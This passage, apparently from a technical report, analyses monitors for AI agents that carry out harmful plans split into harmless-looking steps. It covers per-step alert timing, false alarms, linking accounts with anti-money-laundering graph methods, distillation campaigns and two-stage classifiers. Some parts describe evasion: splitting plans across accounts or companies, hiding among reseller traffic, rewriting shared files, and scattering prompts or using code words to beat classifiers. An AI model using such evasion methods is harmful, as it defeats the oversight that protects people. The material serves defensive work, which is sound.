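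Decomposed plans become suspicious gradually, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them will often produce an alert during preparation. Alerts are easier to time when the harm begins at one definite step. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that work normally until they commit a violation, such as sending data to an outsider. A language model that judged each step in context caught 95.4% of the violations and flagged 5.6% of harmless traces, and 89% of its detections came within three steps of the start of the violation. A monitor with 847 text patterns caught 86.1% but flagged 77.8% of harmless traces, and only 23% of its detections came within that window, about what random timing would achieve.

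### Alerts when the agent refuses

The refusal traces test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. Each copies the start of a harmful trace, then has the agent refuse to continue. In one version, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never acts on the plan. The benchmark counts any alert on such a trace as a false positive. With most models, monitors that judge the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of these traces, far above the 10% limit.

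Early alerts are again the cause. The copy and the original are identical up to the refusal, so a monitor that flags a phishing draft in one also flags it in the other. These monitors usually score the refusal itself as harmless. The 10% limit does not prevent the problem because the researchers applied it to ordinary tasks, which contain little of this kind of preparation.

The sequential monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the same traces on nine of the ten models tested. It also scored the refusal as suspicious, typically between 8.0 and 9.3. A refusal that mentions fraud is good evidence that the user's requests looked fraudulent, and the sequential monitor is prompted to assess the tasks, not whether the agent carried them out.

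Such an alert is false if the monitor is checking the agent, because the agent behaved well. If the monitor is tracking the user's account, the refused attempt is worth recording, especially if the user later requests the remaining pieces in a new session. A deployer can record the attempt without interrupting anyone.

A monitor can also look more useful than it is by catching requests the model would refuse anyway. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in three degrees of bluntness. Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless requests, recall was up to 6.4 times as high on requests the model refused as on those it answered. These were single requests, but the subtasks of a decomposed plan are also worded indirectly. The agent complies in every harmful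 trace of the October benchmark, so refusals do not inflate the benchmark's recall figures. A deployer who measures recall on real traffic should count completed attacks separately from refused ones.

### Choosing a monitor for blocking or for review

An early block still prevents harm. With thresholds fixed in advance, the sequential monitor flagged 93% of decomposed plans before the agent completed the final goal, compared with 90% for extract-and-evaluate. Each monitor flagged 8% of harmless traces. Timing matters mainly because a monitor might interrupt innocent people. Early blocks stop drafts and searches, which are also part of the work of recruiters, IT staff and security testers. The benchmark's harmless traces are ordinary tasks, so the 8% rate probably understates how often a monitor would interrupt people in those jobs.

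A deployer that blocks actions should therefore judge the agent's action, with the history as context, before the tool call runs. The same monitor also covers planted instructions. Extract-and-evaluate and the action monitor do this best, and the evidence does not clearly favour either. With fixed thresholds, extract-and-evaluate had better timing on Gemma 4 (38% of first alerts fell inside the window, against 21% for the action monitor), but the two were about level on Qwen3.6 (38% and 40%). Extract-and-evaluate also needs twice as many calls.

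A monitor can respond to an early warning sign without blocking the agent. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor, *StepSafe*, to let the agent continue until a risk becomes visible, then ask for clarification, and stop the agent while that can still prevent the harm. A version with 4 billion parameters intervened at the last useful step, or one step before it, in 59% of unsafe traces. It also intervened in 20% of safe traces. Four large commercial models used as monitors flagged between 11% and 25% of safe traces, and two guards that judge whole traces flagged 59% and 65% of them. A clarifying question is a small inconvenience to an innocent user, but a malicious user can lie in response, as many of the attackers in Cisco Talos' logs did.

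Even rare false positives add up over a long session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions will have at least one wrong block. Anthropic makes these errors tolerable by letting the agent look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

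User approval is a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. User approval also offers no protection when the user is the attacker, so a monitor for decomposed plans should report repeated blocks to the provider's staff.

A deployer that reviews sessions afterwards can have the monitor read each finished trace once, which would take 6,000 tokens in the earlier example instead of 93,000. The timing of the first alert no longer matters, so the deployer can choose a monitor by its recall and false alarms. A monitor that judges intent suits a review of user accounts, since it also picks up attempts that the agent refused. If the review is of the agent's conduct, including its response to planted text, a monitor that judges actions is better suited. In the email trace, review comes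 too late to recover the stolen information, but the provider can still close the account and warn the company.

A monitor that flags 10% of harmless sessions is impractical for either use on a large service. When the limit was 2% of harmless sessions, Gemma 4 had no workable threshold in five of the six pairings of a monitor (single-message, sequential or action) with one of the two kinds of attack. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alerts were on safe traces in four combinations of monitor and test set.

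Reading flagged sessions a second time, more carefully, can reduce false alarms, as it did in Anthropic's two-stage monitor, but longer reasoning does not always improve a monitor. In the October benchmark, asking for step-by-step reasoning made Gemma 4's answers 49 to 80 times as long and raised its AUC on decomposed plans by 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6's answers 38 to 113 times as long and lowered its AUC with all four prompts tested.

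## Linking accounts, agents and companies into a network

A capability inventory and a careful reading of each session both fail if an attacker gives each part of a plan to a different account. Isak and Dressman gave each attacker only one user ID in their tests, but they suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to get in large numbers, such as payment cards, devices and internet (IP) addresses. Banks have long done something similar to catch smurfing.

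### From a list of payments to a scored group

Banks start by turning their records into a *graph*, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each node is an account, and each edge is a transfer pointing from the payer to the recipient. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. On May 3, account A pays $1,400 to account C. On June 1, C pays 1,200 Swiss francs to account D, and on July 7, D pays $1,100 to A. These payments look unremarkable as rows in a table, but in the graph they form a *cycle*, a strong sign of laundering because the money has returned to where it started. D's bank handles only the second and third payments, so it cannot find the cycle.

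The next step is to merge nodes that belong to the same person or organisation, using identifiers such as a name, address or phone number. If this step misses a match, one launderer appears as two unrelated people. It can also wrongly merge two unrelated people, who then look like a single launderer.

The bank can then search the graph for known shapes. In a *fan-in*, many accounts pay one, and in a *fan-out*, one account pays many. Altman and colleagues built eight such shapes into AMLworld, their collection of artificial payment data. The search software they used looked for money that spreads out and comes together again within six hours, and for other shapes within one day, so it would miss the cycle above, which took two months. In one AMLworld dataset, only 19% of the laundering payments belong to one of the eight shapes. The rest look like wages, supplies and other ordinary spending.

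Finally, the bank scores groups of accounts. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, start by measuring how closely a payment ties two accounts together:

weight = amount ÷ everything the payer sent + amount ÷ everything the recipient received

Suppose a launderer hides a transfer by sending it through a busy shop. The launderer's account pays the shop $9,000, which is all it ever sends, and the shop receives $900,000 in total. The link's weight is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The shop's other income makes the second term tiny but doesn't affect the first, so the link remains strong.

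Tariq and colleagues use a random walk to form a group around an account. The walk starts at that account, follows payments in proportion to their weights and repeatedly jumps back to the start. Accounts it visits often enough join the group. One account can belong to several groups, just as one launderer can work for several criminal networks. A program then compares the groups on features such as number of accounts, turnover and how much money passes through the central account, and gives the most unusual groups the highest scores.

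### How much laundering these methods find

Researchers rarely get access to real payment data, and nobody knows how much laundering it contains. Most of the evidence therefore comes from synthetic data, where researchers know which payments are laundering because they created them.

The data is synthetic in both AMLworld and *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Tariq and colleagues used real data on 385,100 accounts at Libra Internet Bank. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the test data contained about the same share of laundering as the full dataset. The AMLworld rows are for payments, and the other rows are for accounts.

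| Test | Data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld, more laundering | Synthetic | 47% | 0.02% | 69% |
| AMLworld, less laundering | Synthetic | 20% | 0.02% | 37% |
| Hertha, banks alone | Synthetic | 44% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Hertha, banks and payment system | Synthetic | 49% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Tariq and colleagues, top 1% of accounts | Real | 79% | 0.9% | 12% |

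The AMLworld rows come from a neural network that learns from the graph. In the dataset with less laundering, only about one payment in 1,950 is illicit, so even with a false positive rate of 0.02%, nearly two in three alerts are wrong.

The result on real data is less impressive than its recall suggests. The bank had 600 anomalous accounts, but flagging the top 1% meant flagging 3,851, so about seven of every eight flags were wrong. The paper gives separate results for alerts and for reports, which suggests that the labels record what the bank had already noticed. If so, any laundering that the method found but the bank had missed would count as a false alarm. An older method also reached 82% on the alerts at the same cutoff. The new method did better on the reports, with 95.5% against 85%, but its percentages are consistent with a total of only 22 cases.

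Its clearer advantage is that it would save a lot of time for an analyst who has to check every account that comes with an alert. At the strictest cutoff, each alert came with a group of 23 accounts on average, compared with 103 for another older method. Discarding the most ordinary accounts first reduced its average to 17.

### What a wider view adds

Hertha compared monitoring of the same crime by eight simulated banks and by the operator of their payment system. Each bank had full details of its own customers but data on only its own part of the network. The operator had data on transfers between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. Each bank and the operator flagged 1% of accounts, about the share that was actually illicit.

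The operator alone found 39% of the illicit accounts, fewer than the 44% that the banks found. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The operator's broad view helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and with kinds of scheme absent from the models' training data, where it raised recall from 33% to 41%. Banks that relied on the operator's scores alone did worse than they did with their own monitoring. A broad view with little detail therefore works better as a supplement to detailed knowledge of customers than as a replacement for it.

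The differences are larger in BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), which simulated payments across six countries. Fixed rules applied by each bank alone detected at most 25% of the launderers. A neural network that learned from the graph detected about 80% when it had payments from all six countries. Models trained on labelled examples, using payments from one whole country, produced roughly 75% fewer false positives than the rules. This figure is relative, so a bank cannot use it alone to work out how many innocent customers it would flag.

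Aurora's conditions were also favourable. No data was missing, laundering patterns stayed the same over time, and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days. The BIS Innovation Hub itself concluded that trials with real data are essential.

Providers of AI agents also have few confirmed cases of decomposed plans to train a model on. In Hertha, models trained on labelled cases found 39% of illicit accounts. Models that only looked for anomalies found 6%, and 92% to 95% of their flags were wrong. A provider that starts by looking for unusual groups of accounts should therefore expect mostly false alarms.

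Graph methods can also filter alerts from an existing system. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites a model that removed a third of the false positives from a rule-based system's alerts and kept 98.8% of the true ones. If 950 of every 1,000 alerts were originally false, about 633 false alerts would remain and precision would rise from 5% to about 7%. This would save analysts time, but most of the alerts they reviewed would still involve innocent customers.

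### Real networks with uncertain labels

Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers can study a real network without a bank's permission. The 2019 Elliptic dataset is a graph of Bitcoin transactions. A 2023 extension, Elliptic++, added more than 822,000 wallet addresses, according to *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) introduced Elliptic2, which labels groups of linked nodes instead of single transactions. Each node is a set of addresses that probably belong to one person or organisation.

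The payments in Elliptic2 are real, but the labels rest on the assumption that a path probably represents laundering if money travels along it from a known criminal source to a legitimate service without changing owners. *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (2024) therefore labels a group suspicious when its senders are illicit and its receivers are legitimate, and licit when both are legitimate. A high score on this data would show that a model can recognise such paths, but not how often it flags innocent groups in the much larger unlabelled part of the network.

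In 2017, researchers examined a simple structure around Bitcoin exchanges that they thought might reveal laundering, but it turned out to be mainly exchanges moving money between their own hidden addresses or to one another. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics* concludes that network structure alone does not reliably identify laundering. AI providers should expect the same problem with large customers, whose ordinary activity also involves many connected accounts.

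### Building the graph for agents

A monitor of agents can use the same method with different nodes, including user accounts, the access keys that programs use, payment cards, IP addresses, devices, targets, and artefacts such as files or web pages. An edge can mean that an account pays with a card, connects from an address, works on a target or uses a file.

A shared payment card helps show who pays for the accounts, but it is weak evidence that their users are working together. The nearest equivalent to a bank transfer is an artefact that one account produces and another uses, like the login page in the phishing experiment. If a page from one account turns up in another account's session, the monitor has evidence that the two accounts are working on the same task. It can look for exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of files, and for edited copies by comparing their text. An attacker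 who rewrites each artefact before passing it on can defeat the fingerprint check and weaken the text comparison.

Links also differ in strength. Suppose five accounts share a card, and a random walk steps from one of them to the card and then to any of the five. It has a one in five chance of landing on a particular account. If 20,000 accounts share a university's IP address, the chance is one in 20,000. The walk that Tariq and colleagues use therefore automatically gives less weight to links through widely shared identifiers, whereas a rule that merges all accounts with a shared identifier would treat all 20,000 accounts as one user.

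### Five accounts on one card

In a made-up case, five accounts each obtain one part of a phishing kit aimed at the same hospital:

| Account | What it obtained | Parts in its own inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name and role of an employee | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | The employee's email address | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | A copy of the hospital's login page | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | A password-reset email | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | The same email with a link to the page | 1 of 5 |

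A monitor that needs four parts to raise an alert raises none on any single account. If all five accounts use the same card, the monitor can combine their inventories as it combines one user's sessions. The group then has all five parts, so the monitor raises an alert.

Now suppose a university or a company that resells access to the agent pays for many accounts with one card. Each account has a 2% chance of producing a given part in a month, independently of the others, and nobody is planning an attack. The chance that the combined inventory is full depends on the number of accounts:

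| Accounts on the card | Chance that someone has a given part | Chance that the group has all five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.0008% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 92% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A shared payment card is useful evidence of coordination among five accounts, but it is almost no evidence when the accounts belong to a whole university. Requiring more parts of a harmful plan to be present before flagging a group would not help, because the university's accounts together already include all of them.

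Requiring a common target helps much more, as it did with the user who worked for 20 clients. If the university's 2,000 accounts spread this work evenly over 500 organisations, the chance of a full set targeting at least one of those organisations in a month is about 0.13%. But people at a university do a lot of work for the university itself. If a tenth of this work concerns its own staff and login page, the chance of a full set targeting the university is about 91%.

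Artefacts passed between accounts can provide further evidence. In the attack, account 5 needs the email from account 4 and the page address from account 3. At the university, most of the parts come from people who have never exchanged anything. But members of its IT department do exchange files, so a reviewer would still have to ask what the work was for. A sensible monitor would therefore compare accounts that share a card, but alert only when they also share a target and pass work to one another.

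An attacker can weaken each of these links. Using a different card for each account removes the first link, but the accounts can still be linked by their target and artefacts. Hiding among a reseller's customers is a bigger problem, because it makes the card uninformative without the attacker having to obtain new ones.

Removing large customers from the graph would make this worse. In tests on synthetic data, Tariq and colleagues discarded accounts with unusually many transactions or counterparties, reasoning that they were probably legitimate businesses. Together with a filter on payment types, this raised recall, weighted by the money involved, from 45% to 71%. But if an AI provider exempted its busiest resellers in the same way, attackers could avoid detection by buying access through them. It would do better to keep each reseller's customers as separate nodes, which requires the reseller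 to pass on an identifier for each one.

### Thousands of accounts behind one campaign

The largest public case of account linking at an AI company concerns *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

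Much of the access came through commercial services that resell Claude without permission. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so banning accounts one at a time achieved little.

Anthropic linked the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign through their shared payment methods and identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. IP addresses and technical details of the requests helped to connect accounts with the laboratories. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but some of the request details matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed some of the findings.

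A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

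This is good evidence that a provider can link accounts on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it can find a decomposed plan. Distillation needs enormous numbers of similar requests, and their similarity helps to connect the accounts. The five accounts in the phishing example each make a different request, perhaps only once. Identifiers such as cards and IP addresses could still link them, but a search for repeated prompts would find nothing.

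The evidence also comes from Anthropic, which says it was the victim and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It expresses high confidence in its attributions but gives no false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent accounts its methods would flag. Those could include the accounts of people who bought access from the same resellers without knowing about the distillation.

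### Plans that cross company boundaries

An attacker can also divide a plan among several companies' models, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) described early on. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without safeguards. In the paper's experiments, such combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone. The company with the capable model may never receive a harmful request, and the weaker model may run on the attacker's own computer, where nobody monitors it.

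When the parts of a plan do go to companies with monitors, those companies could in principle compare records, as some banks do. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform for exchanging such information, with six large banks in 2024. Participating banks can share details of a customer whose behaviour shows enough warning signs.

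Both arrangements depend on at least one bank becoming suspicious first. Suppose one AI company has two of the five phishing parts, another has the other three, and each requires four for an alert. Neither raises an alert, so neither has a reason to contact the other, although together they have all five. Sharing information after an alert can help trace the rest of a campaign, but it cannot produce the first alert.

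Five Dutch banks tried to avoid the problem by founding a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, in 2020 to search their combined payments for patterns. The Dutch data protection authority objected to a planned law that would let banks monitor payments together, because it would expose the payments of people whom nobody suspected. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation largely limits such sharing to higher-risk customers. Conversations with an AI model can reveal far more than a list of payments, so the same objection would apply more strongly to pooling every user's activity.

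Aurora tested technical ways to protect privacy. Encrypting all the data in a form that computers could still analyse was impractical because the encrypted files were too large. As a compromise, Aurora encrypted only the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment details. With this protection, a central system covering all the countries detected about 75% of launderers, and separate national systems detected about 60%.

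In *federated learning*, another arrangement, each bank trained a shared model on its own data and passed on only the changes to the model. This reduced false positives by about 40% compared with rules at separate banks, while the central systems reduced them by up to 80%. Federated learning helps each bank recognize laundering, but it doesn't connect accounts at different banks. AI companies that share attack patterns or train a detector together would have the same limitation. Their monitors might improve, but the two parts at one company and the three at the other would remain in separate inventories.

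AI companies now mostly share information of this general kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out a March 2025 agreement that allows members of the industry body to exchange information on weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Threat information can include possible attackers and technical indicators of an attack. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members had shared security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership.

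Distillation has led companies to share evidence about particular campaigns. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to spot and block distillation attempts. An indicator such as an IP address lets another company search its own records without receiving anyone's conversations. The search could uncover the other half of a decomposed plan, but only if someone has detected the first half and the attacker used the same address at both companies.

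### When companies hide who owns them

Shared identifiers help less when an attacker sets up several companies, each with its own name, address and card. An ownership register can link these companies without evidence from their behaviour. For example, it can connect five companies that have the same owner but have never paid one another, and so have no links between them in a graph of their payments.

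On August 11, 2026, FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control them. It also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already supplied. Foreign companies covered by the rules must still report their foreign owners. Investigators therefore lose a central record that could have linked US shell companies before any suspicious payment. Banks can still ask customers who owns them, and investigators can still use bank records, but each bank's records cover only its own customers.

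The register was imperfect evidence of ownership because a criminal can name someone else as the owner, and Altman and colleagues note that requirements for accurate ownership information are difficult to enforce. AI companies never had access to the register, so its end does not directly remove a source from their monitors. A provider that wants to know whether two corporate customers have the same owner has to ask them and check their answers.

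Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says are most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks make each additional account harder for an attacker to get, but they also delay students, security researchers and small companies.

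## Setting the alarm level and counting false alarms

Whether a monitor uses a running score, a capability inventory or a language model's rating, the defender must decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more decomposed plans but also wrongly flags more people. Because nearly everyone on a large service is harmless, a monitor that does well in a test can still produce a thousand false alerts for each real one.

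### From a test result to the share of alerts that are real

Precision depends on recall (*R*), the false positive rate (*F*) and the base rate (*b*). Harmful cases that the monitor flags make up a share *bR* of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up a share (1 − *b*)*F*. Therefore:

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

The action monitor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* caught 94.3% of harmful decomposed plans when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless traces. Suppose a service handles one million traces, 100 of them harmful. At that limit, the monitor would catch about 94 of the harmful traces and raise about 100,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in 1,060 would be real.

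For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only about 94 false alerts. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,600, without any drop in recall.

The calculation is shorter with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a trace is harmful by the alert's likelihood ratio, *R* ÷ *F*. For this monitor the ratio is 9.4, and the odds before an alert are 1 to 9,999. The ratio would have to be about 10,000 for an alert to make harm as likely as not.

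Isak and Dressman report an F1 of 84.0% and a recall of 75.0% for Magnet, their capability inventory. Its precision in their test follows from these two figures:

precision = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.63 ÷ 0.66 = 95.5%

The Magnet paper describes the 336 scenarios as balanced but does not state the exact split. If half were attacks, the false positive rate was recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision, or about 3.6%. Magnet judges users rather than single traces, so the equivalent example is a service with one million users, 100 of them attackers. At that false positive rate, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and flag about 35,700 harmless users, which is a precision of 0.2%.

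A different mix of attacks and harmless scenarios would change this result, but precision on the large service would still be low. If a third of the scenarios were attacks, the false positive rate would be 1.8% and precision would be 0.4%. If two thirds were attacks, they would be 7.1% and 0.1%.

Magnet's F1 would fall from 84% to 0.4% on this service with no change to the monitor. The benchmark's results omit F1 for this reason.

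The table shows how precision changes with the base rate. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half the alerts would be real, for a monitor with a recall of 94.3%.

| Base rate | Precision, action monitor | Precision, Magnet | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 17.5% | 1 in 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.2% | 1 in 10,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009% | 0.002% | 1 in 1.06 million |

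Nobody knows the base rate of decomposed plans, but a defender can choose which traffic to examine. Suppose 10,000 of the million traces involve both a login page and an outgoing email, and these contain 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the action monitor runs only on those traces, it catches 85 plans and raises about 990 false alerts, for a precision of 8%. The real precision would probably be lower, because harmless traces with a login page and an email resemble phishing more than ordinary work does, which would raise the false positive rate above the 10% used here.

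### What each extra catch costs

Average precision can hide how little a defender gains by lowering the threshold a little further. In a made-up example, a monitor scores the same million traces from 1 to 10:

| Alert at a score of | Plans caught, of 100 | False alerts | Extra false alerts per extra plan caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 40 | 100 | – |
| 8 or more | 70 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 7 or more | 85 | 10,000 | 600 |
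| 6 or more | 94 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 adds 30 false alerts for each additional harmful plan caught, which many defenders would accept, but lowering it from 7 to 6 adds 10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm and on what an alert does to the person flagged. A defender might accept far more false alerts to stop a weapon than to stop a phishing email, so a monitor that covers several kinds of harm needs a separate threshold for each.

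In practice, the number of alerts that staff can review often determines the alarm threshold. If they can handle 500 alerts per million traces, the false positive rate cannot exceed about 0.05%. The defender can find the threshold by scoring a large sample of ordinary traces and choosing the score that only 0.05% of them reach. The defender needs examples of attacks to measure recall at that threshold, but not to set it.

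Published tests of agent monitors are too small to show how the monitors perform at such low false positive rates. The benchmark has 583 harmless traces for decomposed plans. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,600 would take about 32,000 harmless traces with no false alerts.

The scores can also be too coarse. An average of five whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can take only 46 values, and harmless traces often get one of just a few of these values, sometimes including the highest. A monitor that outputs a probability allows finer adjustment, unless it also gives its highest probabilities to many harmless traces.

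### When a monitor scores every step

A monitor that checks each action separately has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session. If it flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 39.5% of harmless 50-step sessions at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To flag only 1% of those sessions, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 5,000 per step.

Errors in real sessions tend to cluster, which reduces the number of sessions flagged. If the monitor flags half the steps in a few unusual sessions and none elsewhere, the same 1% of steps falls in only 2% of sessions. The defender therefore has to count flagged sessions directly, because their number can't be worked out from the rate per step alone.

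Requiring several flags before an alert also reduces false alarms, but it makes the monitor miss more harmful plans. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with an independent probability of 1%, only 1.4% of harmless 50-step sessions get three or more flags. If a decomposed plan has six relevant steps and the monitor flags each with a probability of 50%, the chance of at least one flag on those steps is 98%, while the chance of at least three is 66%.

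### Screening in stages

A defender can keep a sensitive monitor and send its alerts to a slower, more careful check. Suppose this check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it examines the users whom Magnet flagged in the example of one million. If its errors are independent of Magnet's, these are the results:

| | Attackers flagged, of 100 | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
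|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet alone | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2% |
| Careful check alone, on everyone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Magnet, then the careful check | 67 or 68 | 357 | 16% |

The two likelihood ratios multiply, so an alert from Magnet raises the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 21, and a flag from the careful check raises them by another factor of 90. The careful check also examines only about 36,000 users instead of a million. But the combination misses about a third of the attackers, because an attacker escapes if either monitor doesn't flag them.

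The 16% depends heavily on the language model's false alarms being independent of Magnet's. Magnet flags a company's IT worker who copied a login page and wrote a password-reset email because the work contains those components. A language model that rereads the sessions will find the same page and email, so it is more likely to flag this person than a random harmless user.

In the worst case, Magnet has already flagged every harmless user whom the careful check would flag. The check's 1% false-positive rate across all harmless users then produces about 10,000 false alerts, and precision is only 0.7%. A defender should therefore measure the careful check on harmless users whom the first monitor has flagged, because a 1% rate on ordinary users isn't enough to predict precision.

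In the two-stage monitor for Anthropic's coding agent, described earlier, the slower check still flagged about one in 21 of the harmless actions that the quick check had flagged. If a similar second check kept the same share of Magnet's false alerts, precision would be about 4%.

Overlap between monitors is less of a problem when they flag the same attackers. If the careful check also flags every attacker Magnet caught, the combination keeps all 75. Ideally, the two would flag the same attackers but different harmless users. This is more likely if the second check uses evidence that the first did not, such as whether the login page belongs to the user's employer.

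### A two-stage system on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for detecting jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested it on real users' traffic. The system judges one exchange between a user and a model at a time, so it does not combine evidence from separate sessions.

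An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful question through harmless text and having the model put it back together. They got past the answer classifier by having the model use substitute words that meant nothing without the prompt. A single classifier that read each answer together with its prompt was harder to get past, but it cost 50% more to run.

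Screening in stages reduced that cost. In one design, a smaller model that cost about a third as much to run as the main classifier read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the main classifier on everything, and the smaller model accounted for 77% of that total.

The final design replaced the small model with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The protected model already computes these activations as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the main classifier examines the exchange, and the system averages the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight.

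| Design | Computing cost, earlier version = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then main classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gains in security. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the final design. At the earlier version's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

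The final design's traffic figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real traffic without blocking anything. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the main classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million, including any real attacks. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the share flagged is in effect an upper limit on the false positive rate, and a provider can measure that share without labelling any exchanges.

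If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, so precision would be no more than 20%. This is far better than the agent monitors achieve in the same calculation. About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on was flagged, close to the 1% assumed for the careful check. A monitor of decomposed plans would struggle to reach such a low flag rate without missing many attacks, because many people copy login pages or write password emails for work, while most never ask about producing nerve agents.

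Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less closely with the main classifier's than the scores of two text-reading classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the main classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. These results come from jailbreak attempts, so they are evidence that the two miss different attacks, but they do not establish that the two wrongly flag different harmless users. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so a low overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher one among scientists.

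Repeated checks are also an especially serious problem for the probe, because it gives a new score after every token and one flag is enough to stop an answer. Its training therefore averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use it keeps a running average, so a harmful passage can still trigger a flag but a single odd token can't.

The flag rate also depends on which conversations are used to set the threshold. The researchers set the thresholds of the two single-stage designs so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's live traffic, the designs flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. A provider that sets its threshold on someone else's conversations could easily get a flag rate two or three times higher or lower than it intended.

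### What banks' reporting thresholds produce

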